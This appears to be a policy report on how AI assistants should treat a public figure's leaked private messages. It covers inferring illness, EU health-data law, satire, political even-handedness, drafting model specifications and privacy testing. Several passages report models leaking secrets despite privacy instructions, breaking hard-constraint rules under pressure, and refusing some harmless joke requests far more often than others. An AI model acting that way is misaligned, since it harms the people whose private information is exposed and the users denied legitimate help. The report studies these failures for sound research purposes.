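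Even a complete archive of messages to one friend would be lopsided. People often write to a given friend about only one part of their lives, and many write more when something has gone wrong. Ringwald and colleagues think their participants rarely volunteered hostile or impulsive behavior when describing their day, although they admitted it when asked directly. A leaked archive could therefore understate someone's faults as easily as exaggerate them. The problem of judging people out of context, which Jeffrey Rosen described, is thus partly statistical. More text from the same source reduces random error but not the bias in what the source contains.

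The models in these studies are also older than the ones people use in late 2026. Newer models may read people better, but no model can recover facts that a short message does not contain.

### When a correct inference intrudes

If an assistant correctly concludes from the third message that the minister is depressed, a stranger learns of an illness that the minister did not name and may have kept even from the friend, much as if somebody had leaked a page of the minister's medical file.

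Researchers increasingly treat inferring illness from messages as a privacy problem in its own right. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) argues that what people disclose is only part of the risk, because models can infer depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from text that never mentions them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) studies how users react to such inferences and what control they want over them. Both papers are about people who use AI systems. The minister has even less control than those users, since someone else gave the assistant the messages.

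The argument against this view is that drawing conclusions about other people is just thinking. A colleague who sees the minister yawning through a meeting and suspects insomnia has wronged nobody. Privacy rules limit how people obtain and spread information, and the user obtained the message before the assistant said anything. A general ban on inference would also protect misconduct, because it would stop a reporter from comparing the contract message with a list of party donations and concluding that the minister had sold a favor.

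This is a good argument against a general ban, but not against a narrower rule about health. The colleague keeps the guess private, and the reporter's conclusion is about the use of public money. An assistant that names an illness tells its guess to a stranger, and the leak doesn't give that stranger a right to know the minister's diagnosis.

An assistant whose guesses about somebody's health are usually wrong reveals little, but it spreads falsehoods that carry the stigma that worries Davis. As models get better, they will make fewer false claims but intrude more on privacy, because more of their guesses will be right. Greater accuracy therefore does not make it acceptable to diagnose the minister. A strong public need to know could make it acceptable, as with a president who can order a nuclear strike. Even then, an assistant with a handful of messages is a poor substitute for the expert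 witnesses Davis has in mind.

### Inferred health data in EU law

European Union law largely treats an inference about health like any other health information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health, unless an exception applies. Processing includes almost anything a computer does with data.

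The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted such categories broadly. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law under which a public body published declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses and partners, it held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules apply. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacy selling on Amazon, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data because they probably relate to the customer's health, even though the customer may be buying for somebody else.

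In a 2023 ruling about Meta, the court had also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. An assistant that wrongly calls the minister depressed would therefore still be processing health data, and the company behind it could not defend itself by arguing that the diagnosis was only a guess.

The GDPR has an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but the minister's friend leaked the message. EU countries also make exceptions for journalism. The law does not apply to individuals acting for purely personal reasons, which probably covers a curious user but does not automatically cover the company running the assistant. It is less clear how far the company is responsible for an inference that a user asked for.

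These rules distinguish a diagnosis from a summary less clearly than the argument about inference does. The third message mentions sleeplessness and medication, so it is already health data, and restating it is also processing. If a court applied the prohibition strictly, an assistant might not be allowed to summarize the message.

### Four readings of one message

Suppose the third message reads, in full, "Haven't slept in weeks. Started the tablets." An assistant could diagnose the minister, judge their character, describe their tone or state what they wrote.

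The message is not enough evidence to diagnose the minister with depression. The standard American diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine symptoms over two weeks, and one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. The minister mentions only one of these symptoms, poor sleep, which might also come from pain, a new baby or an overactive thyroid. The tablets may be for something other than sleep or mental illness. Calling the minister "possibly depressed" is little better, because the same evidence fits many other explanations and readers will remember the one the assistant named.

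"The minister can't handle pressure" is a judgment about a lasting character trait, but the message covers only a few weeks. It does not mention any pressure, or how the minister dealt with earlier difficulties. The Kent State team's results suggest that a model's rating based on so little text would be close to a guess.

If a user asks about the tone of a minister's leaked message to a friend, the assistant can reasonably say that the minister sounds exhausted, provided it explains which words suggest this and that the friend would be a better judge. The message's short sentences fit that reading, but they also fit a dry joke between old friends. The assistant should not turn its description of the tone into a claim about the minister's condition.

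The statement "The minister wrote that they had not slept in weeks and had started taking tablets" only describes what the message contains, so the evidence fully supports it if the message is genuine. The words "the minister wrote" are necessary because nobody goes weeks without any sleep, and the minister was obviously exaggerating. Even if the statement is accurate, the assistant still has to decide whether to repeat it to a stranger, because it concerns somebody's health.

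If a user asks what is wrong with the minister, the assistant can still give a useful answer by explaining why the apparent promise to the donor's firm, in the message about the contract, would be improper. This is a judgment of an act, and the user can check it against the message. Calling the minister a narcissist would only add an explanation that the messages do not support.

With ten years of messages, an assistant could reasonably say more about the minister's character. It could report that the minister insulted junior staff in 30 messages over six years, cite each one, and mention that the friend chose which messages to release. That would be good evidence of how the minister talks about staff to this friend, but not of a personality disorder. Collecting every passing remark about tablets and clinics in the archive might make an inference about illness more accurate, but it would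 also make the inference more intrusive.

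## Whether mockery needs a different rule

Exaggeration and one-sidedness are faults in a summary of the minister's leaked messages but not necessarily in a joke about them, which is a reason to hold mockery to a looser standard of accuracy. But a summary can mention the minister's insomnia in half a sentence, while a joke about it makes it the whole point. That is a reason to be stricter about private facts in mockery.

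### Ridicule as political speech

Defenders of ridicule see it as one way to make powerful people follow the rules. Fox (2023) argues in *Satire and Stability* that public ridicule is a tangible sanction and that satire therefore helps keep democracies stable. For example, a minister who expects to be ridiculed for rigging a contract has another reason not to do it.

The US Supreme Court gave ridicule strong protection in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). In November 1983 Hustler printed a fake advertisement for Campari, a liqueur. In the real advertisements, celebrities talked about their "first time", meaning the first time they tried the drink. In Hustler's version, Jerry Falwell, a nationally known preacher and political commentator, described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom told readers not to take it seriously.

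Falwell sued the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt, for libel, invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The trial judge threw out the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the advertisement for fact, but it awarded Falwell $200,000 for emotional distress, half of it in punitive damages.

The Supreme Court overturned the award without dissent. It held that public figures cannot win damages for the distress caused by such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who later dissented in *Bartnicki*, called the advertisement "a rather poor relation" of the great political cartoons, but he doubted that anyone could draw a principled line between them. His opinion, which Justia reproduces, discusses Thomas Nast's cartoons attacking William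 "Boss" Tweed and his corrupt associates in New York. Rehnquist reasoned that if jurors could punish "outrageousness", they could punish whatever they disliked. The same worry applies to AI companies, because an assistant that refused every outrageous joke would be enforcing somebody's taste.

The Court did not decide whether people may mock a public figure with private facts. Falwell's privacy claim had already failed at trial, and the advertisement revealed nothing about him because Hustler had invented its contents. A joke about the minister's tablets is different because it uses a true fact that strangers know only from the leak. The ruling also does not cover jokes about private people such as the aide or the brother.

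The jury found that no one could reasonably believe the Campari interview, but a parody text message in the minister's voice can look exactly like a real leaked one, especially after someone crops it out of the assistant's answer. An assistant should make such a parody too absurd to believe, or put the parody label inside the message itself.

### Humiliation without information

The main argument against mocking leaked private details is that it humiliates people without informing anyone. Someone who laughs at the minister for lying awake learns nothing about how the minister governs. The minister can't easily answer the joke, because a reply would mean discussing the illness in public.

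A series of experiments by Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker suggests that ridicule damages a person's reputation more than direct criticism does. Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people watched a video that either criticized a well-known man directly or made fun of him. They rated both kinds of video as equally critical, but those who watched the funny ones rated the men's reputations lower.

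The videos probably differed in more than their humor, so a later experiment used headlines about José Mourinho, a soccer manager known for losing jobs. A satirical headline again did more harm than a critical one, and the result was the same for an invented person. In another experiment, with 185 people, those who saw the satirical headline rated Mourinho as less capable of intention, complex thought and emotion.

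Earlier research on politicians is mixed. In one study, people who watched political comedy thought better of the US Congress than people who watched ordinary political news. In another, Tina Fey's impersonation of Sarah Palin lowered approval of Palin. The experiments that Kellogg Insight describes are good evidence against the excuse that mockery is only a joke, though they did not involve leaked messages.

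The evidence does not show that ridicule is wrong, since a minister who promises a contract to a donor deserves to lose some reputation. But ridicule's extra damage to reputation, compared with direct criticism, seems to come from people seeing the target as less human rather than learning more about them. That harm is easier to justify when the joke makes a point about the use of power.

A complete ban on jokes about illness would still go too far. In *Taking Humour (Ethics) Seriously, But Not Too Seriously*, Benatar argues that humor is wrong much less often than many people think, and he rejects the claim that certain kinds are always wrong. The same joke would be harmless if the minister asked an assistant for a self-mocking speech about sleepless nights.

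### Jensen Huang's staff meeting

In November 2026 people mocked leaked remarks without relying on anything intimate. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke to staff on 24 November, the day after his reinstatement. Kabas's *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) published his words from audio of the meeting. Huang said that he had violated the company's code of conduct, that this was unacceptable for him and for everyone else, and that in any such case "the facts and circumstances are always going to be evaluated". AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang said he violated code of conduct, source says* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which a person familiar with the matter gives the same account of his admission.

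Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s Leaked Private Remarks Are Absolutely Stunning in Their Hypocrisy*, quotes Huang warning staff that a violation "won't be tolerated". He also quotes Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt, who jokingly recast Huang's explanation as a policy under which the board forgives a violation if punishing it would hurt the stock price, but "this applies only to me".

Even without the humor, Masnick's joke argues that Nvidia has one standard for its chief executive and another for everyone else. How such a large company applies its rules matters to its employees and shareholders, and anyone can compare the joke with the transcript.

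The argument is one-sided. Huang had told staff that the code applied to him too and that he had offered his resignation for breaking it. A fair summary would include this, but a satirist can leave it out.

### Conduct in office or a private weakness

The minister's message about the contract is the same kind of target. An assistant could write, "Bidding stays open until Friday, so that every firm has a fair chance to lose." This joke depends on what makes the promise improper, while a joke about the tablets would not be about anything improper.

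Cartoonists have long mocked politicians' bodies, and Rehnquist mentions Abraham Lincoln's gangling posture and Franklin Roosevelt's jutting jaw. But everyone could see those features. The main objection to a joke about the minister's insomnia is that the insomnia is private, not that it is a weakness.

Hypocrisy makes this distinction harder to apply. Suppose the minister had told Parliament that people who miss work because of stress are lazy, and had cut their benefits. A joke that set this speech beside the message about sleeplessness and tablets would be cruel, but voters would also learn something from it about the minister's policy. A rule against all jokes about health would protect the minister from mockery by the people who lost those benefits.

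An assistant should be willing to write that joke if it has the public statement as well as the private message. It can check whether the joke would still work without the speech. If so, the joke is only about the illness. The hypocrisy also has to be real. A minister who slept badly, took tablets and went to work anyway may have been living by the harsh standard in the speech. Hustler also portrayed Falwell as a hypocrite, but it made up the evidence.

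Companies may have to train models specifically to observe this distinction, because models that try to be funny can fall back on stereotypes. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) compared serious headlines with satirical versions written by language models. The share containing stereotypes rose from 8.5% to 13.8% with GPT-4 and from 9.1% to 18.2% with a model from Mistral. The GPT-4 headlines that human judges found funny contained stereotypes more often than the others, so the judges may have rewarded stereotyping. These models are old and the study tested headlines rather than leaked messages, but a model trying to be funny about the minister's messages would probably make the easy joke about the insomnia.

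### The powerful or a bystander

Many comedians follow a principle called punching up. *Punching up* (Longstaff, 2020) explains that they may mock people more powerful than themselves but never people who are weaker, on the assumption that a little fun is unlikely to harm the powerful. Jazaieri and Rucker's results cast doubt on that assumption, because famous men lost reputation too. A better reason for allowing jokes about the minister is that the minister, unlike the brother and his wife, used public power and should answer for it.

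A joke about the insult can still leave the aide out. For example, an assistant could make fun of a minister who rigs a competition and then complains about other people's competence.

This distinction works well in hard cases if the assistant considers the part each person played in the matter rather than their general rank. If the aide had helped rig the bidding, jokes about that would be fair despite the aide's junior post. If a violent partner had leaked the minister's texts, the minister would be the weaker person in that relationship despite holding high office.

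Models seem to judge power partly by social identity. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes told by a member of one group about a member of another, then swapped the groups. GPT-4o refused 43.8 percentage points more often when a white speaker targeted a Black person than when the roles were reversed. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 67.5 points more often when a wealthy speaker mocked a poor person than when a poor speaker mocked a wealthy one. Grok 4's gap was only 3.8 points for wealth, but 25 for race. On average, the other four models refused 52% of requests for a software engineer's joke about a janitor and 22% of requests for a janitor's joke about a software engineer.

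Kim and colleagues tested groups, not named politicians, and some of their requests were openly malicious. Newer models may behave differently. But if the pattern extended to politicians, an assistant might refuse to mock a minister who grew up poor for rigging a contract, yet mock a wealthy predecessor for the same thing. It should consider the office and what the minister did with it, not the minister's background.

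### Requested jokes and volunteered scorn

An assistant should not mock the minister when the user has asked only for a summary. If it reports that the minister promised the contract before bidding closed, the user can see the absurdity for themselves. Sarcasm would push them toward an opinion they had not asked for. An assistant can easily tell a request for a summary from a request for jokes, and it should follow the most recent one, since a user who wanted jokes a minute ago may now want a straight answer.

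Even when the user does ask for jokes, the minister has not agreed to them, unlike the professor in OpenAI's example. *Roasting Ethics* (2020) proposes that successful roasts draw attention away from an insult's content and toward its form, and that roasting becomes disagreeable when this fails. A roast about a leaked secret is likely to fail in this way because the audience may be hearing the content for the first time.

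### One reader or a pile-on

In an online pile-on, many people attack one person at once. Forty insulting replies sent to the aide's account could be frightening, while a joke that one user reads and forgets barely affects anyone. An assistant can often tell the two apart from the request, for example if the user wants dozens of variations or includes the target's account name.

However, publicity does not make a joke wrong. Fox's argument depends on publicity, because a joke that only one person reads cannot deter a minister. A larger audience increases whatever good or harm a joke already does. With a million readers instead of one, a satirical column about the contract would do more good, and a joke about the brother's marriage would do more harm. The size of the audience therefore cannot settle whether an assistant should write the joke.

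A better guide is whether the user wants to inform the public or bombard a person. The assistant could write the column but refuse to write a hundred abusive texts to send to the minister, even if they were all about the contract. A protest postcard is a harder case, since thousands of constituents might each choose to send the same joke to the minister's office. But that is ordinary political pressure, unlike one user posing as a crowd.

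The distinction between private use and publication is still the least reliable of the four, because a user can later post a joke written for private use. An assistant that would not write a joke about the marriage for publication has little reason to write it for one reader.

### Jokes about both parties

An assistant that mocks one party's leaks but declines to mock the other's takes a side. Tests of political bias have so far provided little evidence about jokes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) scored how evenly models helped with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Some of the requests were for funny stories, but Anthropic did not give a separate score for humor. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. In 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

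Models score much lower on a test of wording. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to praise and condemn 50 pairs of subjects, such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. They scored how similarly each model framed the two sides, and also reran Anthropic's test.

| Model | Even help for both sides (Anthropic's test) | Similar framing of both sides (Phan and colleagues' test) |
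|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

The difference matters for mockery because scorn depends so much on wording. A model could agree to joke about both parties' leaks but tease one politician fondly and treat the other with contempt. The framing scores are less certain than they look because GPT-5.5 graded all the answers, including its own. A low score also does not show which side a model favors. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that, across 290 public figures, conversational models tended to write more positively about those left of center than those right of center. That study is now fairly old, and it did not test jokes either.

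Telling a model to be fair may just make it overly cautious, which in comedy would mean equally weak jokes about everyone. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, its framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

To be even-handed, an assistant should apply the same standard to both parties' leaks, but it doesn't have to balance every joke or write the same number about each party. Rehnquist observed that a cartoonist's art is often "slashing and one-sided", and a user who wants jokes about one minister's contract does not need one about the opposition. If one party's messages reveal a rigged contract and the other's reveal only a divorce, the assistant can mock the contract, leave the divorce alone and tell the user why.

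## How the judgment could be written as a specification

A company that wants its assistant to joke about a rigged contract but leave a divorce alone would put that judgment in a specification, a published document that describes how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The company could write the judgment as a fixed rule, a list of considerations to weigh, or a set of decided cases.

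### A rule, a list or a set of cases

A short, fixed rule such as "Never analyze leaked messages" would make the assistant predictable and treat every party's leaks alike. But if a rival bidder pasted in the minister's message about the contract and asked whether it was grounds for challenging the award, the assistant would have to refuse to help someone the minister may have cheated. The opposite rule, "Analyze whatever the user supplies", would help the bidder, but it would also require the assistant to guess at someone's illness from ten years of passing remarks about tablets and clinics.

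Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behavior the company wants from the model, relies mostly on weighing considerations case by case. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the constitution describes rules as predictable and easy to check but unable to anticipate every situation. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, defended this approach in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself. He thinks models already understand moral common sense, and that a strict rule can make a model behave worse by replacing a good intuition with a crude formula. The constitution therefore contains only a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build biological weapons, and gives reasons for most of its other guidance.

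For leaks, such a list might include the writer's public role, the privacy of third parties, how sensitive the information is, and what the user seems to want. An assistant weighing these could recognize that the minister's health matters more if the minister has lied to Parliament about it, even if nobody at the company had foreseen that lie. But the list fails when a user writes, "Voters have a right to know if the minister is fit for office. What illness are the tablets for?" Fitness for office counts heavily in favor of answering, but the message does not say what the tablets are for, so the assistant would be guessing no matter how strong the public interest is.

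Decided cases work like precedents in court. *Case Repositories* (2023), which Caputo describes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), proposed a way to collect them for AI. The researchers took legal questions from Reddit and asked legal experts which facts would change their preferred answer. A language model then varied those facts to create new cases, and members of the public judged possible responses. In a related method, *Case Law Grounding* (2023), the person or model making a decision looks up similar past cases instead of applying abstract guidelines.

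People can often agree on a case without agreeing on the reason. Supporters of all three views would let the assistant summarize the message about the contract. One group would allow it because the user already has the message, another because the public needs to know, and the third because the minister had no right to keep it secret.

Cases mislead when a new request only looks like an old one. Suppose the company has decided that a summary should leave out the marriage of the friend's brother. In a later leak, the brother's wife owns the firm that is about to win the contract. An assistant that compares the two cases only superficially would leave the marriage out again, and the user would not learn that the minister's friend is related by marriage to the firm's owner. Caputo explains that the law professor Cass Sunstein, who defends reasoning by analogy, accepts that it needs some theory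 of which similarities matter. Caputo therefore recommends using cases to give principles a more definite meaning.

### OpenAI's mixture

In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI explains why it uses four kinds of guidance. Hard rules are mostly prohibitions that users cannot override. Defaults apply when nobody has given an instruction, so that people can predict the model's behavior and still change it. Decision rubrics list what to weigh in gray areas. One rubric, for example, is that a model acting on a user's behalf should prefer reversible steps and keep them in proportion to the task. Short examples show a good and a bad answer to a hard request.

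OpenAI compares this mixture to a constitution and case law. A constitution cannot anticipate every dispute, so governments also need rulings on particular ones. OpenAI does not expect smarter models to remove the need for written guidance, because intelligence alone doesn't settle how to trade one value against another. It judges a rule by whether one reader can write an answer to a realistic request that another reader recognizes as clearly allowed or clearly forbidden.

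OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than this contrast suggests, since both combine a few absolute limits with considerable judgment. On leaks, however, there is a strong case for OpenAI's greater detail, because supporters of rival politicians will compare the assistant's answers and often disagree about what is newsworthy as a matter of common sense. Carlsmith's advice to give the model reasons is still useful. If a specification explains that a bystander's marriage usually gives the public no information about the use of power, the assistant is more likely to notice the exceptions.

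### What ambiguous wording does to models

The largest study of ambiguity in specifications is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025). They started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had models write requests that forced a choice between the two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its costs.

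This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, which the researchers narrowed to a varied set of about 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and a grading model scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged in more than 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues then used three models as judges to check five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. One judge, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models being checked. The judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of the scenarios where the five models had disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they had disagreed most. If five quite different answers all fail, the rules probably conflict and no answer could have passed. The researchers read some of these scenarios and found rules that contradicted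 each other.

The judges often disagreed too. Two judges reached the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, depending on the pair. Overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

One of the judges' disputes was about the rule that would cover the minister's messages. A user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because the Model Spec lets a model push back like a conscientious employee. Claude 4 Sonnet called it a violation because the Model Spec lets users have their own text reworked. Judges who disagree about a family document will probably disagree at least as much about stolen messages.

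Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a bad rule. Models may differ because their makers trained them differently, and a contradiction stays hidden if every model resolves it the same way. The researchers therefore examined the text itself. They divided the Model Spec of 18 August 2026 into 405 rules and had a model search related groups for situations in which no answer could satisfy two rules at once. The model reported 13 possible conflicts, and human reviewers confirmed five. OpenAI has begun discussing them internally.

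Two of the five conflicts involve reworking text. In one, a developer wants only a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which a program will read automatically. Under one rule, the model should translate without comment, but under another it should point out the false premise. The same conflict would arise if a developer's program collected summaries of leaked messages that might be forged. A specification for leaks should therefore state whether a warning about authenticity is part of the summary or a comment on it.

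Rewording a rule can make interpretations more consistent. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed on more than half of the conversations.

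He and colleagues then had a model revise some of the most ambiguous rules. The model changed the opening of one from "Your response must respect everyone's privacy" to "Your response must not infringe upon anyone's privacy". A judge model applied each version using 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law. On a measure where 0 means all 12 methods give the same verdict, disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096.

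Most of the people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the difference could matter a great deal in the minister's case. An assistant that must "respect" the brother's privacy has a reason to leave his marriage out of a summary, while one that must not "infringe" it could argue that repeating a message to someone who already has it does not infringe his privacy. A company should therefore decide what it wants before it looks for wording that models interpret consistently.

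Longer definitions also make labeling more consistent. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested this at Cisco. The company's three documents about harassment, one of them public, had contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts. Berlin and Swanda replaced them with one definition of more than 300 lines, including exceptions and worked examples. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in roughly 47 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.5 of every 1,000 when given the long one.

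Those models were labeling conversations, which is easier than deciding how to reply. The long definition also didn't settle some cases, especially role-play aimed at real people, which might include a mock diary in the minister's voice. The smallest model tested tended to react to harmful keywords and overlook the exceptions, so a detailed specification may work badly in an assistant built on a small model.

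Clear wording does not guarantee that a model will follow a rule, either. *BMMS* (2026) tested models under pressure on rules that the Model Spec marks as hard constraints. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 violated 31.7% of these rules, while two Claude models, which OpenAI did not train, violated 22.0% and 23.2%.

### An illustrative specification

The draft below is this report's illustration, not any company's policy. It applies when a user supplies a public figure's private messages that appear to be leaked. Like the Model Spec, it combines defaults, considerations, hard limits and examples.

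What the assistant does by default:

1. If the user asks for a summary, give the most space to the use of public power. For health, sex or family life, name the topic without details, so that the user knows what is missing.
2. Write jokes only on request, and aim them at how the public figure used power or treated people.
3. If the user asks for a psychological reading, assess what the person did. Describe the tone of a message if asked, and quote the words that suggest it.
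4. If the user asks what a particular message says, answer in a sentence. If the user plans to publish, leave private matters out and explain why.

What changes the default:

5. Public function: a private matter becomes relevant if it contradicts the person's public statements or reveals a conflict of interest.
6. Third parties: leave out the names and private details of bystanders, but include anyone who took part in the public matter.
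7. Health or sexual matters: do not joke about them unless point 5 applies.
8. Signs of targeting: if the user wants to find, pressure or bombard someone, refuse that part of the request.
9. Doubt about authenticity: write "the message appears to show". This wording is part of the summary, even for a user who wants no comments.

What no instruction can change:

10. Do not name an illness or disorder that the messages do not state, identify a private person behind a redaction, or help anyone make a threat.

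When the assistant cannot do everything the user asks, it should offer a partial answer. It can summarize the public part and leave out the bystander, describe a message with the names removed, joke about a different message, or answer the general question behind the request.

Two decided cases show how to apply the draft:

- One message says that the friend's brother is leaving his wife. The summary mentions only that a message concerns another family. If the wife owns the firm that is getting the contract, the summary reports that she is married to the brother of the minister's friend, but still leaves out the separation.
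- A user wants jokes about the minister's sleepless nights. The assistant offers jokes about the contract instead. If the minister has called people who miss work because of stress lazy, it can write a joke that sets the speech beside the message.

The table shows how the draft applies to the four invented messages, assuming the minister has made no public statement about health and the user has not mentioned publishing anything. An asterisk marks each answer on which the three views would still disagree.

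| Message | Summary | Joke | Psychological reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract | Report it in full, because it concerns public money. | Write it, because it makes fun of an abuse of power. | Explain why the promise looks improper, because the user can check that against the message. |
| The "useless" aide | Say that the minister insulted a junior colleague, but omit the name, because the public does not need it.* | Make fun of the minister's manners and leave the aide out, because the aide is a bystander.* | Call the remark contemptuous, but do not call the minister a bully, because one insult does not show a pattern.* |
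| Sleep and medication | Say only that it concerns the minister's health, because it contradicts nothing the minister has said publicly.* | Decline and offer a joke about the contract, because this one would be about a private illness.* | Name no illness, because one line is too little evidence. Describe the tone if asked.* |
| The marriage | Say only that it concerns another family, because the couple have no part in public life.* | Decline, because the joke would humiliate two bystanders.* | Decline, because another couple's separation reveals almost nothing about the minister.* |

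The three views agree only on the message about the contract. The permissive view would allow the assistant to give the user more than the draft does on the marriage, on summaries of or jokes about the minister's health, and on the aide's name, which the draft leaves out. The other two views are broadly consistent with the draft on these points.

The draft compromises on the joke about the minister's manners, the reading of the insult, and the reading of the minister's tone. An editor could accept all three because they keep to the minister's own words. People who want the assistant to decline out of respect would object that the minister wrote those words to a friend in confidence and that they should not be used against the minister.

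Point 4 is also a compromise. It lets the user learn about the marriage by asking directly, which makes its omission from the summary less frustrating but protects the couple less. This tradeoff is reasonable for four messages but harder to justify for a large archive. A full specification would need a separate rule for archives, and probably many more examples of who counts as a bystander.

### Who should decide the disputed answers

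Companies have begun asking the public how models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of contentious requests. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and set others aside.

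The 80% figure probably overstates how closely the Model Spec matches the participants' views. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. All the participants could read English, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

The participants also wrote down what a good answer should do. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 requests, and many conflict. On a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no moral or religious commentary, while another wanted the Islamic context. In a follow-up test, scores based on the criteria predicted an individual's choice between two answers only a little over 60% of the time, but matched the crowd's combined ranking about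 75% of the time. A specification based on public input can therefore reflect the average view fairly well and still disappoint many individuals.

Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2023, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a model. Caputo points out that the majority's principles would govern the model for everyone, including people who voted against them. Participants divided into two groups, which disagreed strongly about whether AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights. The dispute over the minister's health is largely about the same question.

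Hitzig and colleagues list the parts of the Model Spec that their requests drew on, with no separate entry for privacy or for reworking a user's text. These exercises are therefore better evidence about how to consult people than about what the public thinks of leaks. Participants were also asked to judge answers mostly as users would. Nobody took part as the aide or the brother's wife, who would be harmed by a permissive answer and gain nothing from it.

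Different people should therefore decide different questions. Users can choose how harsh a joke about the minister's manners should be, since the minister holds power and the joke exposes no bystander. The minister's health is a question about what voters may know, so a broad range of citizens should discuss it, with time to hear arguments on both sides. A small panel would be a better choice for deciding how much to reveal about the aide and the couple, which should not be left to individual users or a majority vote. The panel would include journalists, privacy specialists and people who have been named in someone else's leaked messages.

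The company would still have to approve the result, because it trains the model and answers for it in court. It should publish its reasons, especially when it overrules a panel. It should also be willing to revise its decisions. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process for the public to keep revising such documents, but warns that a constitution can become too fluid to serve its purpose. It is safest to settle the disputed answers before a real leak, using example cases about invented ministers, because after a leak everybody will know which party a ruling helps.

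## How the judgment could be tested

After a company decides how its assistant should handle leaked messages, it still has to check that the assistant follows that decision and treats every party alike. Existing tests measure how well models keep secrets, how often they refuse harmless requests and how closely they follow a published specification. None appears to include leaked messages from public figures, so the company would have to write its own test.

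### Tests of keeping secrets

Most of the recent privacy tests for language models build on Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, ConfAIde. In its hardest part, a model reads the transcript of an invented meeting. Three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem, and agree that the colleague must not hear about the discussion. They also mention something everybody needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins, and the model must write a summary for all the attendees or a list of tasks for the colleague.

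GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, even though the researchers had told both to protect privacy. The figures are rough because they come from only 20 transcripts. The researchers also checked whether the model had included the deadline, so a model could not do well by leaving everything out.

A model can recognize a privacy norm and still break it. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 493 situations in which sharing a piece of information would be wrong. GPT-4 did well when asked whether sharing was acceptable. But when the models had to write the email or post themselves, GPT-4 leaked the information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, despite instructions to protect privacy. To test its assistant, a company therefore has to paste in the message about the brother's marriage, ask for a summary and check whether the news appears in it, rather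 than ask the assistant whether it would repeat the news.

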